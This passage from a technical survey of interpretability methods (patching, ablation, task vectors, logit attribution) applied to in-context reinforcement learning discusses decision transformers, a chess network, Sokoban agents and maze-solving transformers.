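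Denoising can also make a late component look more important than the steps that led to it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize", because its clean value already includes the head's effect, but restoring only the head is not enough if "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

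*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common inference that components are the mechanism because changing them changes the behaviour. Another set of components might have been just as sufficient, and sufficiency does not imply necessity. The paper supports Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, but this only partly bridges the gap between sufficiency and necessity, since a claim of necessity also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Replacing everything outside a proposed circuit at once is a more demanding test, and is one of the tests of a complete explanation.

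### Kinds of ablation and how they fail

Ablation needs no matched input, so it is useful when researchers can't construct one, but it is less specific than patching. Ablating a head in a transformer acting in Dark Room removes everything the head contributes, which might include information about the agent's position as well as the reward.

| Ablation | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
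|---|---|---|
| Zero | Sets a component's output to zero | Zero may be a value the model never produces |
| Mean | Uses the component's average output over many histories | The average may not match any real history |
| Resampled | Uses the output from another history | Information common to both histories remains |
| Blocked attention | Prevents one position from attending to another | The other positions receive more attention |

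Noising is resample ablation with a matched history as the source. Researchers usually block attention by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. If the query token gave a reward token 70% of its attention, the remaining weights now sum to 1 instead of 0.3, so each one more than triples. A change in the action could come from this increase rather than from the lost reward information.

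All of these methods can push activations outside the range that the model encountered in training. Zhang and Nanda found evidence of this when they corrupted inputs with random noise. On clean sentences, the three name-copying heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. When one name was swapped for the other, the heads attended to the new answer. When noise was added to the name's vector instead, they gave 26% of their attention to the correct name and 21% to the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the name-copying heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with a full recovery (104%) after the swap. It is therefore better to replace part of an input with a realistic alternative than to add noise. In Dark Room, this means moving a reward to another square that the agent visited, rather than adding a random number to the reward.

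*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a patched activation can also be normal in itself but not fit its new context. For example, a clean activation that encodes a reward at step 4 may be useless in a history where the agent was somewhere else at step 4. The book suggests patching unrelated activations as a control and repeating the experiment on new inputs.

Backup heads can also hide part of an ablation's effect. These heads do little until another head is removed, then replace part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would reduce the difference by only 0.6. The effect is usually still visible, but an analyst who treated 0.6 as the head's full contribution would underestimate it by a factor of about three.

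### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used patching to test whether language models compress the examples in a prompt into a single vector that represents the task. Under this hypothesis, given a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the early layers would turn the examples into a task vector, and the later layers would apply it to the query ("Corn") without attending to the examples again.

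In an ordinary run both parts have access to everything, so Hendel and colleagues had to separate them. To keep information about the real query out of the vector, they ended the prompt with a dummy query such as "Plum" and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after layer L. Blocking attention to the query instead had worked poorly. They then ran the model on just "Corn →", with no examples, and replaced the arrow's activation at layer L with the saved vector. They chose L by testing layers on separate data, and the best was around the middle of the network.

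Across 18 tasks with one-token answers and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the transplanted vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, whereas the models reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor a vector.

Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the vector can override examples that are still in the prompt. In one test, the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list, while the vector came from a prompt about picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time. Without the vector, it had picked the last item 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector 77% and 95% of the time. So the models rely heavily on the vector even when the prompt contains examples. Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model builds or uses the vector.

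### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. Their corrupted prompts kept the example inputs but shuffled the answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated a task. For each head, they computed its average output over many intact prompts for a task, inserted that average into the corrupted run, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this increase over many tasks and prompts.

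Only a few heads had much effect. In GPT-J, a language model with 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the ten with the largest effect and summed their average outputs on a task to get that task's function vector. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, whereas Hendel and colleagues had overwritten the activation. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples.

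| Model and intervention | Shuffled answers | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average residual stream added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), none | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B), function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The vector from ten heads thus worked much better than the one from the whole residual stream, which also contains a lot of information unrelated to the task. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the same method to models that process images.

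However, the heads that Todd and colleagues' method selects may not be the ones that represent a concept most generally. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared these function-vector heads with heads whose activations reflect a concept regardless of the prompt's format, such as open-ended or multiple-choice. The top 20 heads of each kind hardly overlapped, and patching between formats still picked out the function-vector heads. A head can therefore hold general information about a task without driving the answer, so a list of causally important heads can omit some of what the model represents.

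### Where a single vector fails

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if it performs nearly as well as the full set of examples and better than no examples. Not every task meets this standard. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single example blended from the real ones. For simplified transformers without a softmax, the paper proves that such blends arise in certain solutions to the training problem, and that a single layer given one blended example can apply only a rank-one matrix to the query. Such a matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so it cannot map both x to y and y to x unless y equals x or −x.

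This implies that task vectors should fail on two-way tasks, and in Llama-7B they mostly did. Vectors for turning lower-case letters into capitals were 91% accurate, and vectors for the reverse were 99% accurate. When the prompt mixed both directions, ordinary in-context learning was still perfect, but the vector's accuracy dropped to 55%, about what guessing the case would give. The antonym task was an exception at 73%, perhaps because opposites behave roughly like x and −x. In Llama-13B, adding several vectors to a prompt with four examples raised accuracy on two-way tasks slightly, from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5%.

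If Dong and colleagues are right, the limitation may be harmless in Dark Room, where a single rewarded transition identifies the goal. Dark Key-to-Door has two hidden locations, so one blended transition might not be enough.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied when these vectors appear in Gemma models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors taken after more examples worked better. The other two were counting tasks, such as counting the fruits in a list of three items. The models got better at these with more examples, but even vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of that performance. Li and colleagues suggest that tracking a changing state may require information from several tokens or layers.

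Li and colleagues could usually transfer a task with the vector from the colon just before the answer, but hardly ever with vectors from the other formatting tokens, even though a probe could identify the task at almost all of them. The effect often weakened as the answer got longer. When a prompt called for different operations on successive words, the vector typically supported only the first operation. Information about later operations appeared at the commas before their answers.

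*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that most of this evidence comes from easy tasks with one-token answers. Each action in Dark Room is also a single token, but reaching the goal takes a sequence of actions.

### Patching an episode history

Changing one example in a language prompt leaves the others valid, but changing an early reward in an episode history can make the later actions inconsistent, because they depended on that reward. For example, an agent that found a reward at A in its first episode will probably walk straight to A in the second. If a researcher moves only the first reward to B, the history shows an agent that ignores its reward and keeps going to A. The later rewards at A would also have to change, since there is only one goal.

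The simplest solution is to change only the last episode before the query, provided the agent found no reward before then. Histories of random movement also work because their actions never depended on rewards. If the model instead generates a new history after the change, the comparison mixes the effect of the reward with the effects of the new actions.

Regenerated histories can also have different lengths in tasks where episodes end early. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, handles unequal inputs by copying activations only at the positions both inputs share. This may be adequate for text, but the 30th position could fall in the first episode of one history and the second episode of the other. Matching positions by episode and step would be better. In a causal transformer, activations before the first difference between the inputs are identical in both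 runs, so patching them should change nothing.

Repeated evidence is another difficulty. Suppose the goal is four moves from the centre and the agent stays there once it arrives. A single 20-step episode then contains 17 rewards, any of which is enough to locate the goal. Corrupting only one may have no effect, even if the model depends completely on rewards. The researcher should corrupt all the rewards together, then restore them one at a time or in groups.

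Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They took head outputs from runs in which a small Qwen model solved arithmetic problems step by step and inserted them into runs in which the model answered immediately. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching a selected set of heads together moved the output towards that of the step-by-step runs.

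Dura and colleagues also tried activations from a different problem, which had a weaker effect, and random activations, which had no effect of that kind. Both controls would be useful for episode histories. Activations from a history with a different goal should send the agent towards that goal, while random activations of the same size should not send it towards any particular place.

A patch at one query token directly affects only one action. On the next step, the model processes a new query token and, unless the researcher patches again, bases its choice on the original history, so an agent could take one step towards A and then turn back towards B. For longer texts, Todd and colleagues added their function vector at every new token. A researcher could do the same at every step of an episode and report both the change in the first action and the number of moves needed to reach the goal.

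### Transplanting a learned policy

Hendel and colleagues' experiment suggests a test of whether a model compresses a long history into a "task vector" for a policy. A researcher would take the query token's activation from a run with a long history, insert it into a run with no history, and see whether the agent heads straight for the goal.

The method needs one important change. In Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the query word and the arrow are separate tokens, so overwriting the arrow leaves the query intact. In a model with one token per transition, the query token holds the agent's current square. Overwriting it would replace that square with the one from the old run, and the model might just repeat the old run's action. Adding a difference avoids this. For a goal g and layer L, let

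v(g) = average over s′ of [ h(history, s′) − h(no history, s′) ]

where h is the residual stream at the query token after layer L, the histories all come from rooms with goal g, and s′ is the current square. Averaging over many squares should cancel out information about any one of them. The researcher then starts an episode with no history and adds v(g) at every query token, including on squares left out of the average. (*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), which studies language models doing several tasks at once, offers a model for the sampling: it uses 100 prompts of 60 examples each and picks the layer by accuracy.)

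In the decision-pretrained transformer, the researcher would instead add the vector at the last context token, in a run whose context contains only one unrewarded transition.

A fair score is the share of the history's benefit that the vector restores:

(return with vector − return with no history) / (return with history − return with no history)

The return should be measured over a whole episode. The agent should also start on different sides of the goal, because a vector that merely means "go right" would appear to work when the agent starts on the left. This problem is most likely in late layers, where the model may already have selected an action. Token position may also confound the result, since the query token comes much later in the sequence after a long history than after none. Vectors from other goals provide a check. If each vector sends the agent to the goal it came from, the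 vectors carry more information than the length of the history or the recorded agent's stage of learning.

The researcher can then repeat the conflict test by adding the vector for goal B to a run whose history contains rewards at A. If the agent goes to B, the model relies mainly on the vector. If it goes to A, the later layers may still be reading the history directly.

A successful transplant would be evidence that the model stores something like a goal location and works out each move from it. The model could do this by returning to a rewarded place, acting on a belief or planning with a map. A model that looks up what it did on earlier visits to the current square would probably fail the test, because it retrieves a different transition on each square and averaging would blur them together. A model that needs a separate Q-value for each of 5 actions on 81 squares would probably fail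 too, because 405 independent numbers do not fit in a 64-dimensional residual stream. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the policy could also be spread over several tokens or layers, as Li and colleagues suspect for counting tasks. If the transplant failed, the researcher could transplant activations at several layers together before concluding that the model has no compact representation of its policy.

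## Circuit studies of decision transformers and planning agents

A few researchers have used these methods on networks that choose actions to earn a reward: small decision transformers, the move-selecting network of a chess engine, and agents that play Sokoban. None of these networks has to learn a new task from its context, but the studies are still useful because they trace actions to particular heads and tokens. The chess and Sokoban studies also test for planning, one of the rival explanations in Dark Room.

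### Splitting an action's score into parts

The simplest of these models has one layer and two attention heads. Joseph Bloom, working with Paul Colognese, trained it for *Decision Transformer Interpretability* on a grid task where the agent must reach a green square while obstacles move at random. The agent receives a reward that shrinks with time for reaching the goal, and −1 for walking into a wall or an obstacle. Any of these events ends the episode. The training data were episodes that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent produced while learning. Like other decision transformers, the model receives a target return, such as 0.9 for quick success or −1 for failure.

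Bloom removed the normalisation steps so that the action scores would be easier to separate. The context held only the target return and the current observation, since a one-step context had performed most reliably. The final residual stream at the observation token is then a plain sum, which gives

logit(forward) − logit(right) = (u_forward − u_right) · (e + a₀ + a₁ + f)

where u is the vector of output weights for an action, e the embedding of the observation, a₀ and a₁ the outputs of the two heads, and f the output of the feed-forward part. Multiplying out the bracket gives each component's contribution to the preference for "forward". This is logit attribution. It uses a difference between two logits because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference ignores the third action, "left", but Bloom found that the logits for left and right were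 strongly correlated.

The model had learned three kinds of behaviour, and the target return switched between them.

| Target return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Doesn't avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.90 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

Bloom then replaced each component's output with its average and watched what the agent did. Without head 1, it hit obstacles at a target of 0.9. Without head 0, it entered the goal from above at a target of −1, which the intact model does not do. When it approached from the left, it entered the goal only when Bloom removed the feed-forward part. So the model has no single component for goal avoidance. Removing head 0 also changed what the feed-forward part contributed, because that part takes the head's output as input, and attribution alone would have missed this indirect effect.

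For obstacle avoidance, Bloom could also explain how head 1 works. The head divides its attention between the target return and the observation. When the square in front is empty, it attends more to the target return, which favours moving forward if the target is positive. When there is an object in front, it attends more to the observation, and its output weights lower the score for "forward". The claim that a positive target favours moving forward is weaker than the rest, because Bloom measured how far the target's embedding points towards "forward" (1.13) without applying the head's value and output matrices, which could change the direction.

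The input format also shaped the circuit. Bloom had coded objects and colours as plain numbers, so that an obstacle (6) looked like three quarters of a goal (8). For the square in front of the agent, the embedding contributes roughly

0.27 × object number − 0.742 × colour number

to the preference for "forward" over "right". That comes to −3.17 for a wall, 0.14 for an obstacle, 0.27 for empty floor and 1.42 for the goal. The embedding alone thus steers the agent away from walls but hardly distinguishes obstacles from empty floor, which may be why head 1 took on that job. A Dark Room model that receives coordinates as plain numbers could develop similar quirks, so it is better to give each row and column its own input.

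Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept. He chose training settings that encouraged an interpretable model, and considers the result only weak evidence that the approach will work on larger models. The method is easy to apply elsewhere. In the patching example, where D was the logit for "right" minus the logit for "down", attribution would split D among all the heads in a single run. Normalisation complicates the split because it divides the residual stream by a number that depends on every component. A researcher can fix that number at its value in the original run. The contributions then sum exactly to D for that run, but not after an ablation.

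### A decision transformer that has to remember

Bloom (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, moved to a task that requires memory. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and turns towards the matching object at the end. On the usual route it sees the first object, called the "instruction", only at the start. The model, MemoryDT, has three layers with eight heads each. Its context holds 26 tokens, or about nine steps, each with a target return, an observation and an action. Its input resembles an episode history more closely than that of any other model in this section.

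Bloom patched the observation that contained the instruction and found that information moved from there directly to the latest observation token, where the model chooses its action. Patching the target return was less informative. MemoryDT receives the same target at every step, so Bloom had to change all the copies together. The middle layer's feed-forward block then restored 87% of the logit difference, while the last layer's restored none. Bloom thought this might be a mistake, but it could be correct, because the middle layer's output can reach the action scores through the residual stream, bypassing the last feed-forward block. Bloom had not worked out a full circuit at that point.

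The sequel, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), looked at how the model encodes the instruction. Each observation enters the model as a sum of learned vectors, one for each item at each position, such as "key at (2, 6)". The researchers collected the vectors for keys and balls at positions where the agent might see the instruction. The direction in which these vectors varied most separated keys from balls regardless of position. The researchers concluded that the model had a general "instruction" feature, and predicted that adding two balls elsewhere in the first observation would make the model act as if the key beside the agent were a ball.

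The prediction was mostly right. Two decoys together usually produced 80–90% of the effect of actually swapping the instruction, and at most 92%, even though such observations never occurred in training. Changing the activation along the feature's direction had about the same effect as the decoys, which also worked on a similar model trained on the same data. Single decoys were less consistent. In one case, a key in one position had 43% of the effect of the pair, while a key in the other position had 3%.

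The feature does not fully explain the decision. The correct turn depends on the instruction and on which side each object is on, so reversing the instruction should always reverse the turn, but it did not for one layout with a high target return. The analysis also covers only how a single observation enters the network, not how later layers combine the instruction with the layout.

Predicting the response to an input new to the model is a stricter test than explaining a response already observed. In Dark Room, the agent can enter the goal from any side or stay on it. If the model has a general direction for "the goal is here", that direction should appear in the activations for all these rewarded transitions after the first layer or two. A researcher could estimate the direction from entries on three sides and check whether it also appears for entries from the fourth.

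### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger model, the neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with an external search through possible moves, but they used the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that picks a move in one forward pass. Each of the 64 squares is a token, and every square can attend to every other, so there is no causal order.

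"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. Each has one best line of play: Leela's move, the opponent's reply, and Leela's follow-up. The corrupted boards for patching come from trying many small changes to the position and keeping those that greatly affect Leela's choice of move but hardly affect the weaker network's. Such changes should have little effect on simple rules that both networks have learned, so any large effect on Leela is more likely to come from looking ahead.

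Patching the square where the follow-up move lands, in layer 10, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of only 0.55. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. Setting only the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe predicted the follow-up's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised network.

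Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a particular piece. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, they blocked the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except back to the square it came from. This should hide what the rook could do next while leaving the follow-up itself visible. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

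These results apply to unusually tactical positions. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% in the original collection. This is often because Leela has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play, which they would call search.

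*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) did test this, on 609 puzzles where Leela gave each of two lines a probability of about one half. Corrupting the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh in the line (counting both players' moves), although probes decoded the seventh poorly. The head in layer 12 seemed to respond to certain patterns of squares whether they arose early or late in the line, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz acknowledges that this could be either true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

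Even when a network looks ahead correctly, it may not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's residual stream into the network's final output stage to show which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. They found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the complete network got wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and the probe still reached up to 79% accuracy. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward layer.

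Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. The correct move is usually a forcing one, often part of a sacrifice, while the move Leela chooses is usually quiet. When they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but with the same shift Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general collection that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general bias toward attacking moves, which chess puzzles favor, rather than from recovering solutions that Leela had already found.

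### Plans in Sokoban and mazes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent plays on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes. It is a recurrent network, not a transformer, and has three layers whose hidden states have the same grid shape as the board. It updates these states three times before each action. Its designers gave it no model of the game, so if it plans, it must have learned to do so from rewards.

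Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They began by probing for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The labels, which can also be "never", come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode. The probe for a square saw only the 32 activations at that square, and it did far better than a probe on the raw board.

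The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent began with a short route that could not work and replaced it with a longer one. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, which Bush and colleagues liken to a parallel two-way search. They also report that changing the plans inside the network steered the agent.

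The probe results alone do not establish that the agent searches. A linear probe on the raw board can compute very little, so its failure shows only that the agent had done a lot of processing. The successful steering is better evidence that the agent uses what the probes decode. There is also behavioural evidence. Mohammad Taufeeque and others found in 2024 that agents of this type perform better with extra computation at test time, and Bush and colleagues report that this ability appears in training at about the same time as the plans. The description of the search itself is the least certain part of the account because it rests mainly on examples.

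In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues use tools including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis to support a related claim, that transformers use an internal map of a maze to solve it. Using such a map is not evidence of search, because a model could know which squares connect and still choose each step with a simple rule, such as moving closer to the exit.

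### Telling search from recognition

Representing a future state, using it and searching over several futures are separate claims. The table shows the best evidence for each.

| Claim | Chess network | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| It represents a future state | Probes predict where the follow-up lands: 92%, compared with 15% in a random network | Probes predict future steps and pushes much better from activations than from the board |
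| It uses that representation | Corrupting it lowers the odds of the correct first move | Changing the plan steers the agent |
| It compares several futures | Corrupting one line often favours the other | The decoded plan sometimes drops a bad route for a better one |

The Sokoban experiment gives a stronger kind of evidence that the network uses the information, because steering shows that a specific change produces a specific new behaviour, while corruption shows only that the network depended on the information. The chess results with two lines come close to this, because the corruption favours a particular alternative.

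The evidence for search is weaker in both. A network that had seen thousands of similar positions could recognise two familiar attacks, store the follow-up for each and play whichever pattern matched better. Corrupting one follow-up would then make the network favour the other attack, even without any search. If an agent does search, longer routes should also take more updates to complete, and rejected routes should appear before the final one. This is easier to see in the Sokoban agent because it repeatedly updates the same board-shaped memory.

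### Adapting the experiments to episode histories

None of these networks learned to use past rewards in its input. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied takes a single board as input. The Sokoban agent gets the whole level as input and learned the rules in training. MemoryDT has to remember an object, but the rule "go to the matching one" is in its weights, and its context never includes a reward because a reward ends the episode. Jenner and colleagues describe learning algorithms that run in context as quite distinct from the look-ahead they study. A test of in-context learning would compare histories that differ only in their rewards and check whether the plan changes.

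The chess and Sokoban experiments also rely on each square having its own position in the network. In an episode history, tokens represent visits, so one square may have several tokens and an unvisited square has none. To test whether a model looks ahead, a researcher could patch the tokens of earlier visits to squares on the likely route, then compare the effect with patching equally recent visits to other squares. Because attention is causal, the activations at these context tokens cannot depend on where the agent is now. They could store general facts, such as how far each visited square is from the goal, but the model can assemble a route from the current square only at the query token.

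Dark Room is a poor place to look for planned routes. If the goal is three squares to the right, a probe that can read the agent's and goal's positions could predict the squares in between even if the model never represents them. Walls that move between tasks would also help here, because the model would have to work out the detour. Bush and colleagues' labels (the direction from which the agent will next enter each square, or "never") would fit this task, though the probe would have to read them all from the query token.

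Jenner and colleagues' method of choosing corrupted inputs applies to in-context reinforcement learning with little change. A researcher could train a weaker distilled model, for example with a context shorter than one episode, and keep only the changes to a history that alter the full model's action but not the weaker model's. This would select histories where older experience affects the action. As with the chess puzzles, the selected cases would show that a mechanism exists but not how often the model relies on it.

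The logit lens also suits algorithm distillation, because Laskin and colleagues' model normalises the residual stream after each addition, as Leela does. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the lens to this design by removing the outputs of the later layers while keeping their normalisation steps. The same method could show which action ranks highest at the query token after each layer. A distilled model learns to imitate an agent that is still making mistakes, so the move towards the goal might rank highest at a middle layer before a later layer restores the recorded agent's worse choice. If so, the reward curve would understate how much the model had inferred from its history. The effect should be largest when the history comes from an early stage of training and already contains a reward.

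## A full analysis of a small model in grid worlds and tree mazes

The chess, Sokoban and MemoryDT networks never had to learn from rewards in their input. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied a transformer that has to do this. It reads transitions from an unfamiliar maze and picks the best action there. Their study covers everything from the model's behaviour to a proposed algorithm for each kind of maze, which makes it the closest existing example of a full analysis of in-context reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model uses neither standard model-free nor standard model-based reinforcement learning, and that it stores partial results in its context tokens and reads them when it has to act. They have stronger evidence that the model stores these results than that it doesn't plan.

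### The mazes and the training

The tasks are inspired by experiments on rodents. Some take place in open 5-by-5 grids, and others in mazes shaped like binary trees, where each corridor leads to a fork or a dead end. The model never receives coordinates. Each state is encoded as a random vector, and the vectors are new in each environment, so the model has to work out from the transitions which states are next to each other.

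The transformer has three layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Fang and Rajan trained it with Lee and colleagues' decision pretraining method, but put the query state after the context instead of before it. The context tokens therefore cannot depend on where the agent is now, and the model must have done any computation whose result they hold before it saw the query. If the query came first, finding the same result in a context token would not show that the model had computed it in advance.

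In the main experiments, nearby squares in a grid have similar encodings, much as neighbouring places in a real room look alike. This similarity reveals part of the layout, so Fang and Rajan also tested uncorrelated encodings. They ran a separate check with a six-layer model.

### Behaviour after one reward

Once the context contained a single reward, the model earned close to the maximum return. Q-learning needed much more experience to do the same. This comparison shows that the model learns quickly, but it is weak evidence about how it learns, because the model had already trained on many mazes of the same kind and Q-learning started from scratch.

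Q-learning is also slow partly because of the order of its updates. Updating from the first move to the last carries the reward back only one step per pass, as in the earlier Dark Room example, whereas updating from the last move to the first carries it back along the whole route in one pass. After one backward pass over a six-move route, with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 1 and all estimates starting at 0, the estimates from the first move to the last are 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A model that uses values could therefore still learn from one reward if it updated them backwards.

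The shortcut tests are more informative. They measure whether the model can take a shorter route to the goal than any in its history. In Fang and Rajan's experiments, the model took the shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. A model that copied past actions would not be expected to do this, and a value-based model would do it only if its value estimates spread between squares with similar encodings. The model still missed the shortcut in a substantial minority of tests, so it doesn't always use a perfect map.

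### Maps within and across environments

Fang and Rajan next compared the model's representations of different states. The representations came to reflect an environment's layout as the model read more transitions from it. They also aligned across environments, even though the encodings had nothing in common.

This rules out a model that only looks up each encoding as an arbitrary label, but it doesn't show that the model needs the map. The work on Llama and word grids showed that mixing each state's vector with the previous state's can produce a map as a by-product. Alignment across environments is harder to explain by such mixing, but only if researchers compare the activations themselves. Mixing would give every grid the same pattern of distances between squares, but in different directions of the residual stream for each grid. If the same direction corresponds to "further east" in two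 rooms, the model must have translated both rooms' random vectors into a common format.

### Looking for values

A standard model-free learner stores how good each action is, without representing where the action leads. If the model worked this way, its activations should contain these values. Fang and Rajan fitted probes for value and found too little support for this explanation.

The result is evidence against the model storing a table of values in a linear format. Lack of space cannot explain it, because even with five actions per square, a 5 by 5 grid has only 125 Q-values, which would fit in 512 dimensions. But a linear probe can miss values that the model could easily compute. Suppose the goal is in the middle of the grid and the activations hold the agent's displacement from it, (x, y). The value depends on the distance |x| + |y|. Every other square has a counterpart on the opposite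 side of the goal with the same value and the opposite displacement, so the best linear prediction is the same number everywhere and R² is 0, even though the displacement completely determines the value.

### Integrated gradients over stored transitions

A model that simulates a route at decision time has to use the transitions between the agent and the goal. To see which stored transitions influence the choice, Fang and Rajan used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The researcher chooses a baseline input x⁰, moves gradually from it to the real input x, and adds up how sensitive the output F is to each input number along the way:

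IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)) / ∂xᵢ dt

The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x⁰), so together they account for the whole difference between the real input and the baseline.

An ordinary gradient at the real input can be misleading when a history repeats itself. Suppose that two transitions both show that "right" leads east, and that one would have been enough:

F = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ = x₂ = 1

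A small change to either input has no effect, so both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients give each input 0.5, because each one affects the output for the first half of the path from a baseline of 0. Repeated evidence is common in episode histories because an agent that wanders at random keeps crossing the same squares.

Fang and Rajan's baseline sets only the recorded actions to zero and leaves the states and rewards unchanged. Since xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ is 0 for every unchanged input, the states and rewards get no attribution. A transition that reveals where the goal is would score 0 if the model ignored its action. The method therefore measures how much the model relies on each transition's recorded action, not on the transition as a whole. Training presumably included no transitions without an action, so the model may behave oddly near the baseline.

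The attributions did not fit a model that follows the transitions from the agent to the goal in order. Fang and Rajan tested this further by blocking attention to stored transitions. In the tree mazes, they also restricted attention and checked whether the remaining connections were enough. Blocking attention to some tokens increases attention to the others, so a loss in performance is harder to interpret than no loss.

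Together, these analyses make a step-by-step simulation at the query token unlikely. The model's three layers give the query token only three rounds of attention, so a long simulation was already not very plausible unless each round covered several moves.

### The angle to the goal

For the grids, Fang and Rajan propose that the model works out the direction of the goal and moves that way:

1. It uses the transitions to place the states in a common two-dimensional space.
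2. It locates the current state and the rewarded state in that space.
3. It computes the angle from the current state to the goal.
4. It chooses the move that points most nearly in that direction.

If the agent is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 2), the displacement is (3, 1) and the angle is about 18° from due east, so the agent moves right. After two moves right, the displacement is (1, 1), and right and up are equally good. The model never has to represent the squares between the agent and the goal.

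This rule produces shortcuts without any search because it uses only positions, not the route by which the agent first found the goal. The shortcut tests therefore can't distinguish it from planning, but a test with walls could. If a wall stood directly between the agent and the goal, an agent that followed the angle would walk into it, while a planner that had seen the wall in its context would go around. The model would first need training on rooms with walls, and might then learn a different algorithm.

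### Tagging the path in a tree

Direction doesn't help in a tree maze, because the path to a nearby leaf may lead back through the root. Fang and Rajan propose that the model links transitions backward from the reward and tags those on the path to it. At decision time, the model checks whether the current state is on the tagged path. If it is, the model takes the tagged action. Otherwise, it moves back toward the root.

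In an example maze with three levels, the root A forks into B on the left and C on the right. B leads to the dead ends D and E, and C leads to F and G. In the history, the agent explores at random and finds a reward at F.

1. The rewarded transition is "C, left, F", so the model tags it.
2. That transition started in C. The move down into C was "A, right, C", so the model tags that too.
3. A is the root, so the tagging stops.

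| Current state | Tagged action | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right |
| B | None | Up |
| C | Left | Left |
| D | None | Up |
| E | None | Up |
| G | None | Up |

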